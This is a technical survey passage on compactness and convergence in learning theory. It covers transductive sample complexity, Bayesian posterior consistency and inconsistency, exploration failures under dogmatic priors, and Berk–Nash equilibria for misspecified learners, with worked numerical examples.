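*Transductive Learning Is Compact* (Asilis, Devic et al., 2024) uses "compact" in a sense familiar from logic, where an infinite system has a property exactly when all its finite parts do. In the paper's model, an adversary picks n points and a hypothesis that labels them. The learner sees all the points and all the labels except one, chosen at random, and predicts the missing label. Its error is the average loss over the n possible choices of missing label. The sample complexity m(ε) is the smallest n at which the error is at most ε and remains so for every larger n.

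A finite projection of a class is a finite set of the labellings that its hypotheses produce on finitely many points. Asilis and colleagues prove that a class has sample complexity at most m exactly when all its finite projections do. This holds when the loss is either a metric with compact closed balls, such as Euclidean distance, or any continuous loss on a compact space. It also holds in the agnostic case, where the labels need not fit any hypothesis and the learner is measured against the best one.

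The same sample size m must work for every finite projection. For example, suppose hypothesis k labels the number k with 1 and all other numbers with 0. A learner that predicts 0 unless it has seen the same number with label 1 has error at most 1/n, so 100 points are enough for an error of 1% on every finite projection and on the whole class. The class of all functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1} has no such m, because for every n it has finite projections that contain every labelling of n points, and no learner can guarantee an error below ½ on those.

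The theorem generalises a result about matching. Suppose infinitely many people each need their own room. Person 0 accepts any of the rooms 1, 2, 3, …, while each person n ≥ 1 accepts only room n. Any finite group can find rooms, but the whole group can't, because the others need every room that person 0 accepts. If each person accepts only finitely many rooms, then by Tychonoff's theorem everyone can have their own room whenever every finite group can. In the learning problem, the learner's predictions correspond to the rooms, and compact balls in the label space correspond to the finite sets of acceptable rooms.

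Without compact balls, an infinite set of possible labels can force a larger loss than any of its finite subsets. Let the possible true labels be a₁, a₂, a₃, …, all at distance 2 from one another. Suppose the learner can also predict labels c₁, c₂, c₃, …, where cₙ is at distance 1 from a₁ to aₙ and at distance 2 from the rest, and the distance between any two of the c's is 1. The learner must label a single point without seeing any examples. If only finitely many true labels are possible, it can guarantee a loss of 1 by predicting cₙ for a large enough n. If all of them are possible, every prediction can lead to a loss of 2. For metric losses and labels that fit some hypothesis, Asilis and colleagues prove that the sample complexities of a class and its finite projections can differ by a factor of 2 but no more. They conjecture that larger gaps are possible in the agnostic case.

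In these results, the learner may use predictors outside the class. If it must output a member of the class, compactness can fail much more severely. When the labels fit some hypothesis and losses are bounded, the results carry over almost exactly to the more common PAC model, in which examples are independent random draws and the learner must succeed with high probability.

### Learning without a hypothesis class

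A learner may also try to succeed without restricting how labels depend on instances. Given independent examples from an unknown distribution over instances and labels, a learner is universally consistent if, for every such distribution, its error probability converges to the lowest any predictor can achieve. This guarantee is pointwise, and no uniform version exists on an infinite space. If 1,000 examples come from a uniform distribution over 100,000 instances whose labels were set by coin tosses, a new instance has not appeared among the examples at least 99% of the time, so the expected error is at least 49.5%.

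A learner can be universally consistent even when the space of instances is not compact. In Euclidean space, a majority vote among the k nearest examples is universally consistent if k grows without bound but more slowly than the number of examples. The distribution of instances may have unbounded support, but it is still tight, as is any single probability distribution on Euclidean space.

In more general metric spaces, nearest-neighbour voting can fail even when other methods succeed. Steve Hanneke, Aryeh Kontorovich, Sivan Sabato and Roi Weiss proved that a universally consistent learner exists exactly when the space is essentially separable, meaning that every probability distribution on it gives probability 1 to some separable subset. Every separable space meets this condition, including the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers, which is not even sigma-compact.

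Most non-separable spaces that arise in practice qualify too. For example, an uncountable set in which all distinct points are at distance 1 is essentially separable unless some countably additive probability is defined on all its subsets and gives every point probability 0. Under such a probability, a finite sample would almost never include the next instance, so all the examples would be equally far from it. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove that a set with such a probability exists.

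## When does a Bayesian agent converge to the truth?

Unlike nearest-neighbour voting, a Bayesian agent has a prior, and whether its beliefs converge depends on how that prior spreads probability around the truth. If the truth is one of the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the proof doesn't assume compactness. In an uncountable class, the truth usually has prior probability zero. The agent can then become certain of a false hypothesis, even if every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

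### A positive weight on the truth

Let μ be the true distribution over sequences of observations, w its prior probability, and ξ the agent's mixture of all its hypotheses. The mixture contains μ with weight w, so every finite sequence x satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x).

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance. A forecaster's log loss on an observation is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that observation. Probabilities of successive observations multiply, so the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence. The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knows μ by log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)), which is at most log₂(1/w), or ln(1/w) in natural units, however long the sequence. For a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the excess is at most 20 bits.

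Hutter assumes a finite alphabet, but the derivation uses only dominance, so it also works when each observation can be any natural number. The hypotheses can form any countable class.

The bound also implies that predictions converge. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* splits the expected excess into one term per step. Each term is the relative entropy of the true distribution of the next observation with respect to the predicted one. The terms are nonnegative and sum to at most ln(1/w), so they tend to 0. Hutter also cites a sharper bound. For w = 2⁻²⁰, it implies that, with probability over 99%, the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions exceeds 0.01 at fewer than 1,200 steps.

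Those steps can come late. Suppose hypothesis n is that every observation is 0 before step n and 1 from then on, and its prior weight is 1/(n(n+1)). If the change comes at step 1,000, the agent incurs a total log loss of about 20 bits, about half of it at that step.

The weight w must also stay fixed as the number of observations grows. Suppose every observation is 1, and a forecaster assigns that outcome probability ½ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … and probability 1 at all other steps. It assigns the first n observations a probability of at least 1/(2n), which shrinks slowly, but its errors never stop. *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* proves that no weight that shrinks to zero, however slowly, guarantees convergence at every step.

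For a class with finitely many continuous parameters, the excess typically grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. For example, an agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has an expected total excess of less than 10 bits over a million tosses of a fair coin. Its average excess per toss tends to 0 as the number of tosses grows.

### Merging of opinions

Let Q be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations and P the agent's. Suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, with Q-probability 1, the total variation distance between the true and the agent's distributions over the entire future, given the first n observations, then tends to 0 as n grows.

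QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves this with the likelihood ratio Zₙ, the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P. Under absolute continuity, Zₙ converges to a limit Z, which is positive with Q-probability 1. The distance between the two forecasts equals

E_P[|Z − Zₙ| given the first n observations] / (2Zₙ).

The numerator tends to 0 and the denominator to a positive number. The proof relies on countable additivity, and the observations can come from any Polish space.

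Dominance implies absolute continuity, so any agent that gives the truth positive weight (a "grain of truth" in game theory) satisfies the condition. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias violates absolute continuity. If the true bias is 0.65, the frequency of heads converges to 0.65 with probability 1, but the agent always gives that event probability 0. The distance between its forecast of the whole future and the true distribution therefore stays at 1, even though its probability of heads on the next toss converges to 0.65.

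Two such agents can still merge with each other. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin with bias 0.65, the distance between their forecasts of the future falls from 0.99 to 0.23. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees merging when the bias is drawn from either agent's prior. It does not cover a fixed bias of 0.65, so QuantEcon relies instead on both posteriors approaching the same normal distribution.

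### Doob's theorem

For uncountable classes, the usual standard is consistency. A prior is consistent at a parameter θ if, when θ generates the data, the posterior probability of every open neighbourhood of θ tends to 1 with probability 1. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that every prior is consistent at all parameters outside a set of prior probability zero. Kleijn's *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) states the theorem for independent, identically distributed observations, assuming that observations and parameters lie in Polish spaces and that different parameters produce different distributions.

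*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives a short proof that the posterior expectation of f(θ) converges to f(θ) for any bounded continuous function f. The posterior expectation is a martingale, and it converges to the expectation of f(θ) given the entire infinite sequence of data. By the law of large numbers, that sequence determines the distribution that produced it, and so determines θ. The limit is therefore f(θ).

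The last step can fail if the observations are not identically distributed, as *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) shows with an example. In a simpler example, θ has a standard normal prior, and the nth measurement of θ has normal noise with variance 4ⁿ. The measurements' total precision is only ¼ + 1/16 + … = ⅓, so the posterior variance never falls below ¾.

Doob's theorem does not identify the exception set. If a prior puts all its probability on one parameter, the set contains every other parameter. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) acknowledges this criticism but points out that many models used in practice have parameter spaces made of countably many finite-dimensional pieces. A prior with positive density on every piece then has an exception set of volume zero. Infinite-dimensional spaces have no comparable notion of volume.

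Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, identify some of the parameters at which the posterior converges to the truth. A parameter is Schnorr random for a prior if it lies outside at least one set in every computable sequence of open sets whose prior probabilities are computable and at most ½, ¼, ⅛, and so on. Under conditions that coin tossing satisfies, a computable prior is consistent at every such parameter, for events whose prior probability is computable. But with a uniform prior on a coin's bias, no computable bias, such as ½, is Schnorr random, because we can compute ever smaller intervals around it. The posterior does converge at these biases, but proving that requires a different theorem.

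### Full support is enough only for finitely many outcomes

Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that, with finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at exactly the parameters in its support. A parameter is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability.

To see why, take a die with true probabilities θ. Per roll, the log-likelihood of another hypothesis θ′ falls behind that of θ by an average of

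D(θ‖θ′) = Σ θᵢ ln(θᵢ/θ′ᵢ),

which is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Outside any neighbourhood of θ, this is at least some c > 0. Close enough to θ, it is below c/2. The likelihoods of the distant hypotheses therefore shrink at least about as fast as e^(−cn), while those of the close ones shrink no faster than about e^(−cn/2). Since the close ones have positive prior probability, they take over.

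With infinitely many outcomes, hypotheses arbitrarily close to θ can have infinite divergence from it. For instance, a distribution may agree almost perfectly with θ on the first million numbers but assign zero probability to some larger number that has positive probability under θ, so the hypothesis's posterior probability falls to zero the first time that number appears.

A prior can exploit this. Let the true distribution P₀ be the coin-toss distribution again, which gives k probability 2⁻ᵏ. Let Q be the corresponding distribution for a coin that lands heads ¾ of the time. List all the distributions D₁, D₂, … on the natural numbers that have rational probabilities and a largest possible value, and let sⱼ be the largest possible value under Dⱼ. The agent gives Dⱼ the prior weight

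2^(−j) × 2^(−4^sⱼ)

and gives Q the rest, which is more than 93%. This prior has full support, because the Dⱼ come arbitrarily close to every distribution on the natural numbers.

The largest of 1,000 observations is at least 8 with probability over 99.9%. A value that large rules out every Dⱼ with sⱼ below 8. The remaining Dⱼ had a combined prior weight of at most 2^(−65,536), and the probability of the data under Q is about 2^(−2,415). So even if every remaining Dⱼ had predicted the data perfectly, the odds would favour Q by more than 2^(63,000) to 1.

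The odds in favor of Q keep growing. The largest of n observations is typically about log₂ n, so the Dⱼ that the data haven't ruled out have prior weight of roughly 2^(−n²) or less, while the probability of the data under Q shrinks only like 2^(−2.4n). With probability 1, the posterior probability of Q converges to 1.

Escape of mass makes this possible. Some Dⱼ always fit the data well, but they lie further and further along the list as data accumulate. Conditional on Q being false, the posterior moves out of every finite set of Dⱼ. The prior weights fall so fast along the list that the low weights of the well-fitting Dⱼ outweigh Q's poor fit. Mass cannot escape this way with a die, because the data never rule out hypotheses near the truth that give every face positive probability.

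Freedman's own construction is more general and does not require Q to have positive prior weight. As Kleijn describes it, the prior puts weight on one sequence of distributions that converges to P₀ and another that converges to Q. The posterior moves outwards along both sequences, but the weights on the first fall so quickly that the posterior concentrates on the second. Freedman shows that the limit can be any distribution, including a defective one whose probabilities add up to less than 1 because some of the probability for the next observation has escaped to infinity. He blames priors with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails", since after any finite sample the agent must still draw conclusions about numbers it has never seen.

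### Inconsistency as the typical case

Freedman showed in 1965 that inconsistency is not limited to priors constructed to miss a given truth. He proved that the consistent pairs form a meagre set among all pairs of a true distribution on the natural numbers and a prior over such distributions. A meagre set is one contained in a countable union of closed sets with no interior. For all pairs outside some meagre set, the posterior never settles, and the expected posterior probability of every nonempty open set of distributions comes arbitrarily close to 1 at infinitely many times.

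Huttegger and colleagues give a version of the proof. Take any distribution Q that gives every number positive probability. Consider priors on finitely many distributions, where one is Q and each of the others gives some number probability zero. If the truth gives every number positive probability, the data eventually rule out every distribution except Q. These priors are dense, and so are the truths that give every number positive probability. Now fix m and ε > 0, and consider the set of pairs of truth and prior for which the expected posterior probability near Q exceeds 1 − ε at some time after step m. This set is dense by the argument above, and it is also open. By the Baire category theorem, a typical pair therefore satisfies the condition at once for every m, every ε and every Q in a dense sequence.

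This doesn't contradict Doob, because a set can be topologically large and still have prior probability zero. Huttegger and colleagues show that arbitrarily close to any pair of a prior and a parameter, there is a computable prior that is inconsistent at a computable parameter. That same prior is consistent, in their computable sense, at every Schnorr random parameter. An agent can ignore the exceptions if it takes its prior to be literally the true distribution of the parameter, but not if it chose the prior for convenience.

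Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians had dismissed the 1963 priors as ones nobody would use, so the two looked for failures of convergence with priors that statisticians had proposed. One of their examples concerns measurements X = θ + noise, where θ is unknown and the noise has an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for θ is normal. The prior for the noise distribution is a Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution over distributions), centred on the Cauchy distribution and made symmetric.

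When no two measurements coincide, the posterior for θ is close to what it would be if the noise were known to be Cauchy. The estimate then lies near values of θ that minimise the average of ln(1 + (X − θ)²). If the true θ is 0 and the noise is 2 or −2 with equal probability, those values are √3 and −√3. Smoothing this noise into a density with a third peak at 0, higher than the other two, satisfies the conditions of the theorem, but the estimate still does not converge to 0. It keeps jumping between two wrong values forever, even though the mean and the median of the data both converge to 0.

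*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) gives a still simpler case. It argues that people wrongly associate inconsistency with contrived priors, though it concedes that its own prior, taken from earlier work, may look contrived. An agent gives probability ½ to a particular continuous distribution H and ½ to a Dirichlet process centred on H. The Dirichlet process produces only discrete distributions, under which values repeat. If its concentration parameter is 1, n observations without repeats favour H by n! to 1, which is over 3.6 million to 1 after ten observations. The agent therefore converges to H even if a different continuous distribution generated the data, provided H has positive density wherever the data fall.

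### Enough weight near the truth

Lorraine Schwartz published a remedy in 1965. Her theorem requires the prior to give positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the true distribution P₀, rather than to every ordinary neighbourhood. A Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood is the set of distributions P with D(P₀‖P) < δ, for some δ > 0. The prior with the Dⱼ violates this requirement because D(P₀‖Dⱼ) is infinite for every j and D(P₀‖Q) is 0.415 bits, so the neighbourhood has prior probability zero for any δ below 0.415 bits.

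The condition generalises the dominance bound. Let w(δ) be the prior probability of the δ-neighbourhood. The agent's mixture is at least w(δ) times the average over that neighbourhood, so by Jensen's inequality its expected excess log loss over n independent observations is at most

ln(1/w(δ)) + nδ.

If w(δ) is 2⁻³⁰ for a δ of 0.001 bits, the total excess over a million observations is at most 1,030 bits, or about 0.001 bits per observation. Since δ can be as small as we like, the average excess tends to 0, even if P₀ has prior probability zero.

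To conclude that the posterior concentrates on a neighbourhood U of P₀, Schwartz also requires tests that distinguish P₀ from the distributions outside U. Their error probability must tend to 0 at P₀ and uniformly over the distributions outside U. Splitting the data into blocks and combining the test results makes the errors exponentially small, say e^(−cn). The hypotheses outside U then contribute about e^(−cn) to the mixture's likelihood relative to P₀, while the Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood with δ < c contributes more. Kleijn shows that suitable tests always exist for weak neighbourhoods. On the natural numbers, weak convergence and convergence in total variation coincide, so the prior condition alone is enough in both senses.

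Schwartz's condition is not always necessary for consistency. In Kleijn's example, a density lies on an interval of width 1 whose location is unknown. The divergence between any two different locations is infinite, because each allows observations that the other excludes. No prior can therefore meet Schwartz's condition, but suitable priors are still consistent.

For distributions on the natural numbers, Freedman had proposed another repair, which directly limits the agent's prejudice about the tails. It treats the total probability as a stick of length 1 and breaks off a random fraction for the number 1, a random fraction of the remainder for the number 2, and so on, with the fractions drawn independently. If each fraction is uniform on [0, 1], for example, the prior is consistent at every distribution. An agent can keep essentially any prior for the first N probabilities and break the stick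 only for the rest. Consistent priors are therefore dense, although the consistent pairs are meagre.

### Sieves and the rate of tightness

In stronger metrics, the tests may not exist, because there are too many distant hypotheses to reject at once. A finite covering number solves this. If N small balls cover the hypotheses outside U, we can test P₀ against each ball separately. Each test has error at most e^(−cn), so the combined error is at most N × e^(−cn).

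When the class is not totally bounded, a sieve lets the set of hypotheses under test grow with the sample. *Both necessary and sufficient conditions for Bayesian exponential consistency* (2008) quotes a version due to Ghosal and colleagues. For each distance ε, it requires sets of densities Gₙ such that, for large n,

- the prior probability outside Gₙ is at most c₁e^(−c₂n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂;
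- the logarithm of the covering number of Gₙ at some radius δ < ε/4 is at most βn, with β < ε²/8.

This gives consistency when combined with Schwartz's prior condition. The second requirement keeps the tests reliable inside Gₙ. No tests are needed outside Gₙ, because the likelihood ratio of any hypothesis to P₀ is at most 1 when averaged over data from P₀. The hypotheses outside Gₙ therefore contribute at most c₁e^(−c₂n) on average, which is less than the hypotheses near P₀ contribute.

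Tightness supplies half of this for free. By Ulam's theorem, any prior on a Polish space is tight, and the compact sets that hold most of its probability have finite covering numbers. *Criteria for posterior consistency* (2013) accordingly suggests building sieves from sets with compact closure. But tightness puts no limit on how large those numbers are. Let N(η) be the covering number, at a fixed radius, of the smallest set we can find that holds all but η of the prior probability. Setting η = c₁e^(−c₂n) turns the two requirements into one:

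N(η) ≤ constant × (1/η)^C for some C, at every radius.

The sieve condition thus requires tightness and also limits how fast N(η) can grow as η shrinks. Suppose it takes 100ᵏ balls to cover the hypotheses with k parameters. If the prior probability of more than k parameters is 2⁻ᵏ, then N(η) is about (1/η)^6.6, and the condition holds. If that probability is 1/(k+1), the prior is still tight, but N(η) grows exponentially in 1/η and the condition fails.

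A failed sieve condition doesn't prove inconsistency. The 2008 paper also gives a test that avoids computing covering numbers. The posterior is consistent if Schwartz's prior condition holds and the distant densities can be covered by sufficiently small sets A₁, A₂, … for which the square roots of the prior probabilities have a finite sum. Probabilities of 4⁻ʲ pass this test, while probabilities proportional to 1/j² do not.

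### Accurate predictions and untried actions

All these results concern the data an agent receives. If the agent acts, those data depend on its policy, so a hypothesis can be right about everything the agent sees and still be wrong about the effects of actions the agent never takes.

Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of ½, and the right lever always gives either 1 or 0. The agent assigns probability 0.05 to the right lever giving 1, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Pulling the right lever once, and switching to the left if the reward is 0, is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.478. Staying with the left lever is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries the right one. If the right lever really gives 1, the agent gets ½ less than it could at every step forever. Both hypotheses agree about the left lever, so the agent's predictions are perfect, but its posterior stays at 0.05. With a discount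 factor of 0.99, trying the right lever is worth about 0.52, so the agent tries it.

Patience does not help if the agent fears a trap. Suppose that under the pessimistic hypothesis, one pull of the right lever instead ends all reward forever. Trying that lever is then worth at most 0.05 at any discount factor, so the agent never tries it. There are only two hypotheses here, so the failure is not due to a lack of compactness.

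*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that a "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any given computable policy forever, provided the policy's rewards stay above a fixed positive level. For each environment in the class, the prior includes a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. It gives the copy far more weight than the original, and AIXI cannot distinguish the two while it follows the policy. In one prediction task, AIXI with such a prior predicts only a third of the bits correctly, fewer than random guessing would on average.

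AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value still converges to the true value. Less extreme priors don't remove the problem either. A policy is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best achievable value in every environment of a class. *AIXIjs* (2017) cites a theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal for any class containing all computable environments. At some point the agent expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, so it stops exploring and collects no more data about what it would have found.

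## What do misspecified and ambiguity-averse learners converge to?

Most of the convergence results so far assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth or come arbitrarily close to it. This assumption often fails when the agent is simpler than its environment. The agent's beliefs may still settle on the hypotheses that fit best, but a noncompact class may contain no best fit. An agent can also use sets of distributions to describe only some features of its environment and try to learn only those.

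### Berk's theorem

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution P₀, and the agent's hypotheses are distributions P_θ with θ in a set Θ. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set he calls the asymptotic carrier. If every neighbourhood in Θ has positive prior probability, this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P₀‖P_θ).

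As in Freedman's result for finitely many outcomes, each observation lowers the log-likelihood of a hypothesis relative to that of the truth by D(P₀‖P_θ) on average. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the agent considers only the biases ⅓ and ⅔. Each head doubles the odds in favour of ⅔, and each tail halves them. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds in favour of ⅔, the hypothesis closer to the truth, have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

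Compactness is used twice. First, if Θ is compact and P_θ varies weakly continuously with θ, then the divergence is lower semicontinuous in θ, so some hypothesis attains the minimum. Second, the hypotheses outside any open neighbourhood of the minimisers also form a compact set, so their divergence exceeds the minimum by at least some c > 0. Finitely many small neighbourhoods cover this set, and under further regularity conditions, applying the law of large numbers to each one shows that all the hypotheses in the set eventually have lower likelihood than a minimiser.

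Even in a compact hypothesis space, several hypotheses can be equally close to the truth. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over the carrier. This can happen with only two hypotheses. If the coin in the example is fair, ⅔ and ⅓ are equally close, and the data multiply the odds of ⅔ against ⅓ by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. With probability 1, d takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the agent becomes almost certain of each hypothesis infinitely often.

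*Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point. For infinite-dimensional classes, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support that are closest to the true distribution. The rate depends on an entropy condition, which limits covering numbers, and on how much prior probability lies near those points.

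### Two classes with no closest hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, and the agent has a uniform prior over the biases strictly between 0.5 and 0.9. The divergence increases with the bias throughout this range. It approaches 0.082 as the bias falls towards 0.5, but no hypothesis attains that value.

The posterior concentrates near the missing endpoint, 0.5. After n tosses, the bias exceeds 0.5 by a roughly exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/(0.8n), which is about 0.001 for n = 1,000. The posterior does not converge to any distribution on the open interval, but the predicted probability of heads converges to 0.5. Adding the fair coin to the agent's class therefore has almost no effect on its behavior.

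The second class does more harm. Let the truth be the coin-toss distribution p again, which gives k = 1, 2, 3, … probability 2⁻ᵏ. For n = 2, 3, 4, …, hypothesis n is the mixture

qₙ = (0.9 − 1/n) × p + (0.1 + 1/n) × (the point mass on n).

For large n, the extra weight on n has little effect on the divergence because n rarely occurs. Every other observation has probability 0.9 − 1/n times its true probability, so the divergence is close to −ln(0.9 − 1/n). The divergence is 0.430 for n = 2, 0.218 for n = 10 and 0.117 for n = 100. As n grows, it approaches −ln 0.9, about 0.105, without reaching it.

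The posterior therefore shifts to ever larger n. Suppose hypothesis n has prior weight 1/(n(n − 1)). After 1,000 observations, the posterior typically puts more than 99.99% of its probability on hypotheses with n above 100, and its median is about 1,600. The median grows in proportion to the number of observations. For each fixed number k, the predicted probability converges to 0.9 × 2⁻ᵏ. These limits add up to 0.9, and the remaining 10% of the predicted probability moves to ever larger numbers.

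This error affects the agent's decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 20 if the next number exceeds 20. After 1,000 observations, the agent thinks the ticket has about a 10% chance of winning, so it values the ticket at about 2 and buys it every time. The true chance is about one in a million. The same happens with any other threshold once the agent has seen enough data.

The two examples have similar excess log loss per observation, 0.082 for the coin and 0.105 here, but they differ in that only the coin's predictions are tight. A coin has two outcomes, so the distributions over them form a compact space and any sequence of predictions has a limit point. Here, each qₙ puts at least 10% of its probability on n, so no single finite set of outcomes captures nearly all the probability of every qₙ. If a class is tight, adding its weak limits gives a compact class, which contains a closest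 hypothesis. Adding a hypothesis "n = ∞" to the second class would require a new outcome ∞, to which the agent would give probability 10% forever although it never occurs.

### When the agent's actions produce the data

If the agent acts, which hypothesis fits best can depend on what it does. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability only to hypotheses that best fit the data the strategies produce. For one player without private information, the measure of fit for a strategy σ is

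K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(Q(·|x)‖Q_θ(·|x)),

where σ(x) is the probability of action x, and Q(·|x) and Q_θ(·|x) are the true and hypothesised distributions of its consequences. Actions the player never takes have no weight, so beliefs about them are free within Θ.

In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside those ranges. If the monopolist always charges 2, it earns 68, but the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which implies that a price of 10 would earn 100. If it always charges 10, every best fit implies that a price of 2 would earn more. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The best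 fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, and both prices appear to earn about 66.7, although they actually earn 68 and 20.

The existence theorem assumes finitely many actions, signals and consequences, and a compact set of parameters in Euclidean space on which the probabilities are continuous. Compactness ensures that a best-fitting parameter exists and helps a fixed-point theorem apply to a map between beliefs. The learning theorem shows that if myopic players' behaviour converges, its limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Here compactness gives a convergent subsequence of beliefs, and small random payoffs make behaviour vary continuously with beliefs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) also notes that behaviour need not converge. Esponda and Pouzo keep the parameter set finite-dimensional because of the inconsistency results of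 Freedman and Diaconis.

An equilibrium may not exist even when the set of parameters is finite. Suppose action A succeeds with probability ¼ and action B with probability ¾. Hypothesis 1 gives these probabilities as 0 and ¾, and makes A the best action. Hypothesis 2 gives both as ¼, and makes B the best action. If the agent ever plays A, hypothesis 1 has infinite divergence because it gives zero probability to a success that can happen, so hypothesis 2 fits best and the agent should play only B. But if the agent plays only B, hypothesis 1 fits perfectly and the agent should play A, so there is no equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such cases by requiring that every parameter can be approximated arbitrarily closely by parameters that give every feasible observation positive probability.

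In another of their examples, the sets are not all finite, and an equilibrium can fail to exist for lack of compactness. An instructor sees a student's first performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent standard normal variables, but the instructor believes that the second equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise. The instructor wants a high second performance, but criticising a good performance s, or praising a bad one, lowers the instructor's payoff by κ|s|.

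Students tend to improve after a bad performance and get worse after a good one, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to harm. If the instructor criticises every performance below a cutoff c, the apparent advantage of criticism is the average performance above c minus the average below c. At an equilibrium cutoff, this advantage equals κc. With κ = 2, the cutoff is about 0.88.

Esponda and Pouzo state that an equilibrium cutoff exists for every positive κ and tends to infinity as κ approaches 0. But no equilibrium cutoff exists when κ ≤ 1, because the average performance above any cutoff c is greater than c and the average below it is negative, so the apparent advantage always exceeds c and therefore κc. With κ = 1, a cutoff of 1 leads to beliefs under which the best cutoff is 1.81, which leads to 2.29, then 2.66, and so on without limit. If performances were distributed symmetrically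 between −M and M, there would be an equilibrium in which the instructor always criticises, believing that praise does great harm and never testing that belief.

### Equilibria with infinitely many states

*On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extends the existence theorem to an agent that moves between infinitely many states. An equilibrium is now a distribution over state–action pairs. One step of the true process must leave the distribution of states unchanged, the actions must be optimal given the agent's belief, and the belief must put probability only on the parameters with the lowest average divergence under the equilibrium distribution.

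The actions and the parameters still form compact spaces, and the transitions are weakly continuous. This excludes the drifting hypotheses qₙ, since no distribution on the natural numbers could serve as their limit. If the states also form a compact space, an equilibrium exists under some conditions on the densities. If the state space is only sigma-compact, like the real line, and payoffs are bounded, Anderson and colleagues replace compactness with three main conditions:

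- The state space is the union of growing compact sets S₁, S₂, …. From any state in Sₙ, the next state is also in Sₙ with probability above some r > 0, which is the same for every n, every action and every hypothesis, as well as for the truth.
- The invariant distributions of the true process, conditioned at each step to stay in Sₙ, form a tight family over all n.
- The divergences are uniformly integrable over the invariant distributions. Alternatively, one parameter is the unique best fit for every state and action, including after conditioning on Sₙ, or the agent's model is correct.

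The first condition makes it possible to restrict the problem to compact pieces, each of which has an equilibrium. The second, usually checked with a Lyapunov condition, prevents mass from escaping as the pieces grow. The third prevents the average divergence from jumping in the limit, as expected utility can when utility is unbounded. The proof uses nonstandard analysis to replace the sequence of pieces with a single infinitely large one.

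One of their examples shows why compact parameters are not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. The state changes from s to a·s plus normal noise, as in the earlier example of a Lyapunov condition, but here the noise has standard deviation b > 0. The agent knows only that a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, so the parameter set is compact and contains the truth. If a < 1, there is an equilibrium, in which the state has variance b²/(1 − a²). If a ≥ 1, there is no invariant distribution and therefore no equilibrium, even though the agent has only one available action.

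For unbounded payoffs, the theorem also requires that payoffs grow at most linearly with the size of the state. The expected size of the next state must be at most a constant plus c times the current size, where c is less than 1 divided by the discount factor (about 1.11 for a discount factor of 0.9). This resembles the growth condition for weighted norms, but it must hold under every hypothesis, including false ones. Anderson and colleagues therefore remove the hypotheses with a > 1 before applying the theorem to a version of the example with payoffs equal to the next state, then check that the resulting equilibrium also works for the original set of hypotheses. Finally, transitions must be continuous in the 1-Wasserstein metric, in which convergence means weak convergence together with convergence of the expected size.

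### Ambiguity that learning removes

An ambiguity-averse agent may hold several priors over the same hypotheses and update each by Bayes' rule. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, use "ambiguity fades away" to mean that the largest total variation distance between any two priors' predictions for the next observation tends to 0. They assume that there are finitely many hypotheses and possible observations, that the set of priors is compact, and that each prior gives every hypothesis positive probability.

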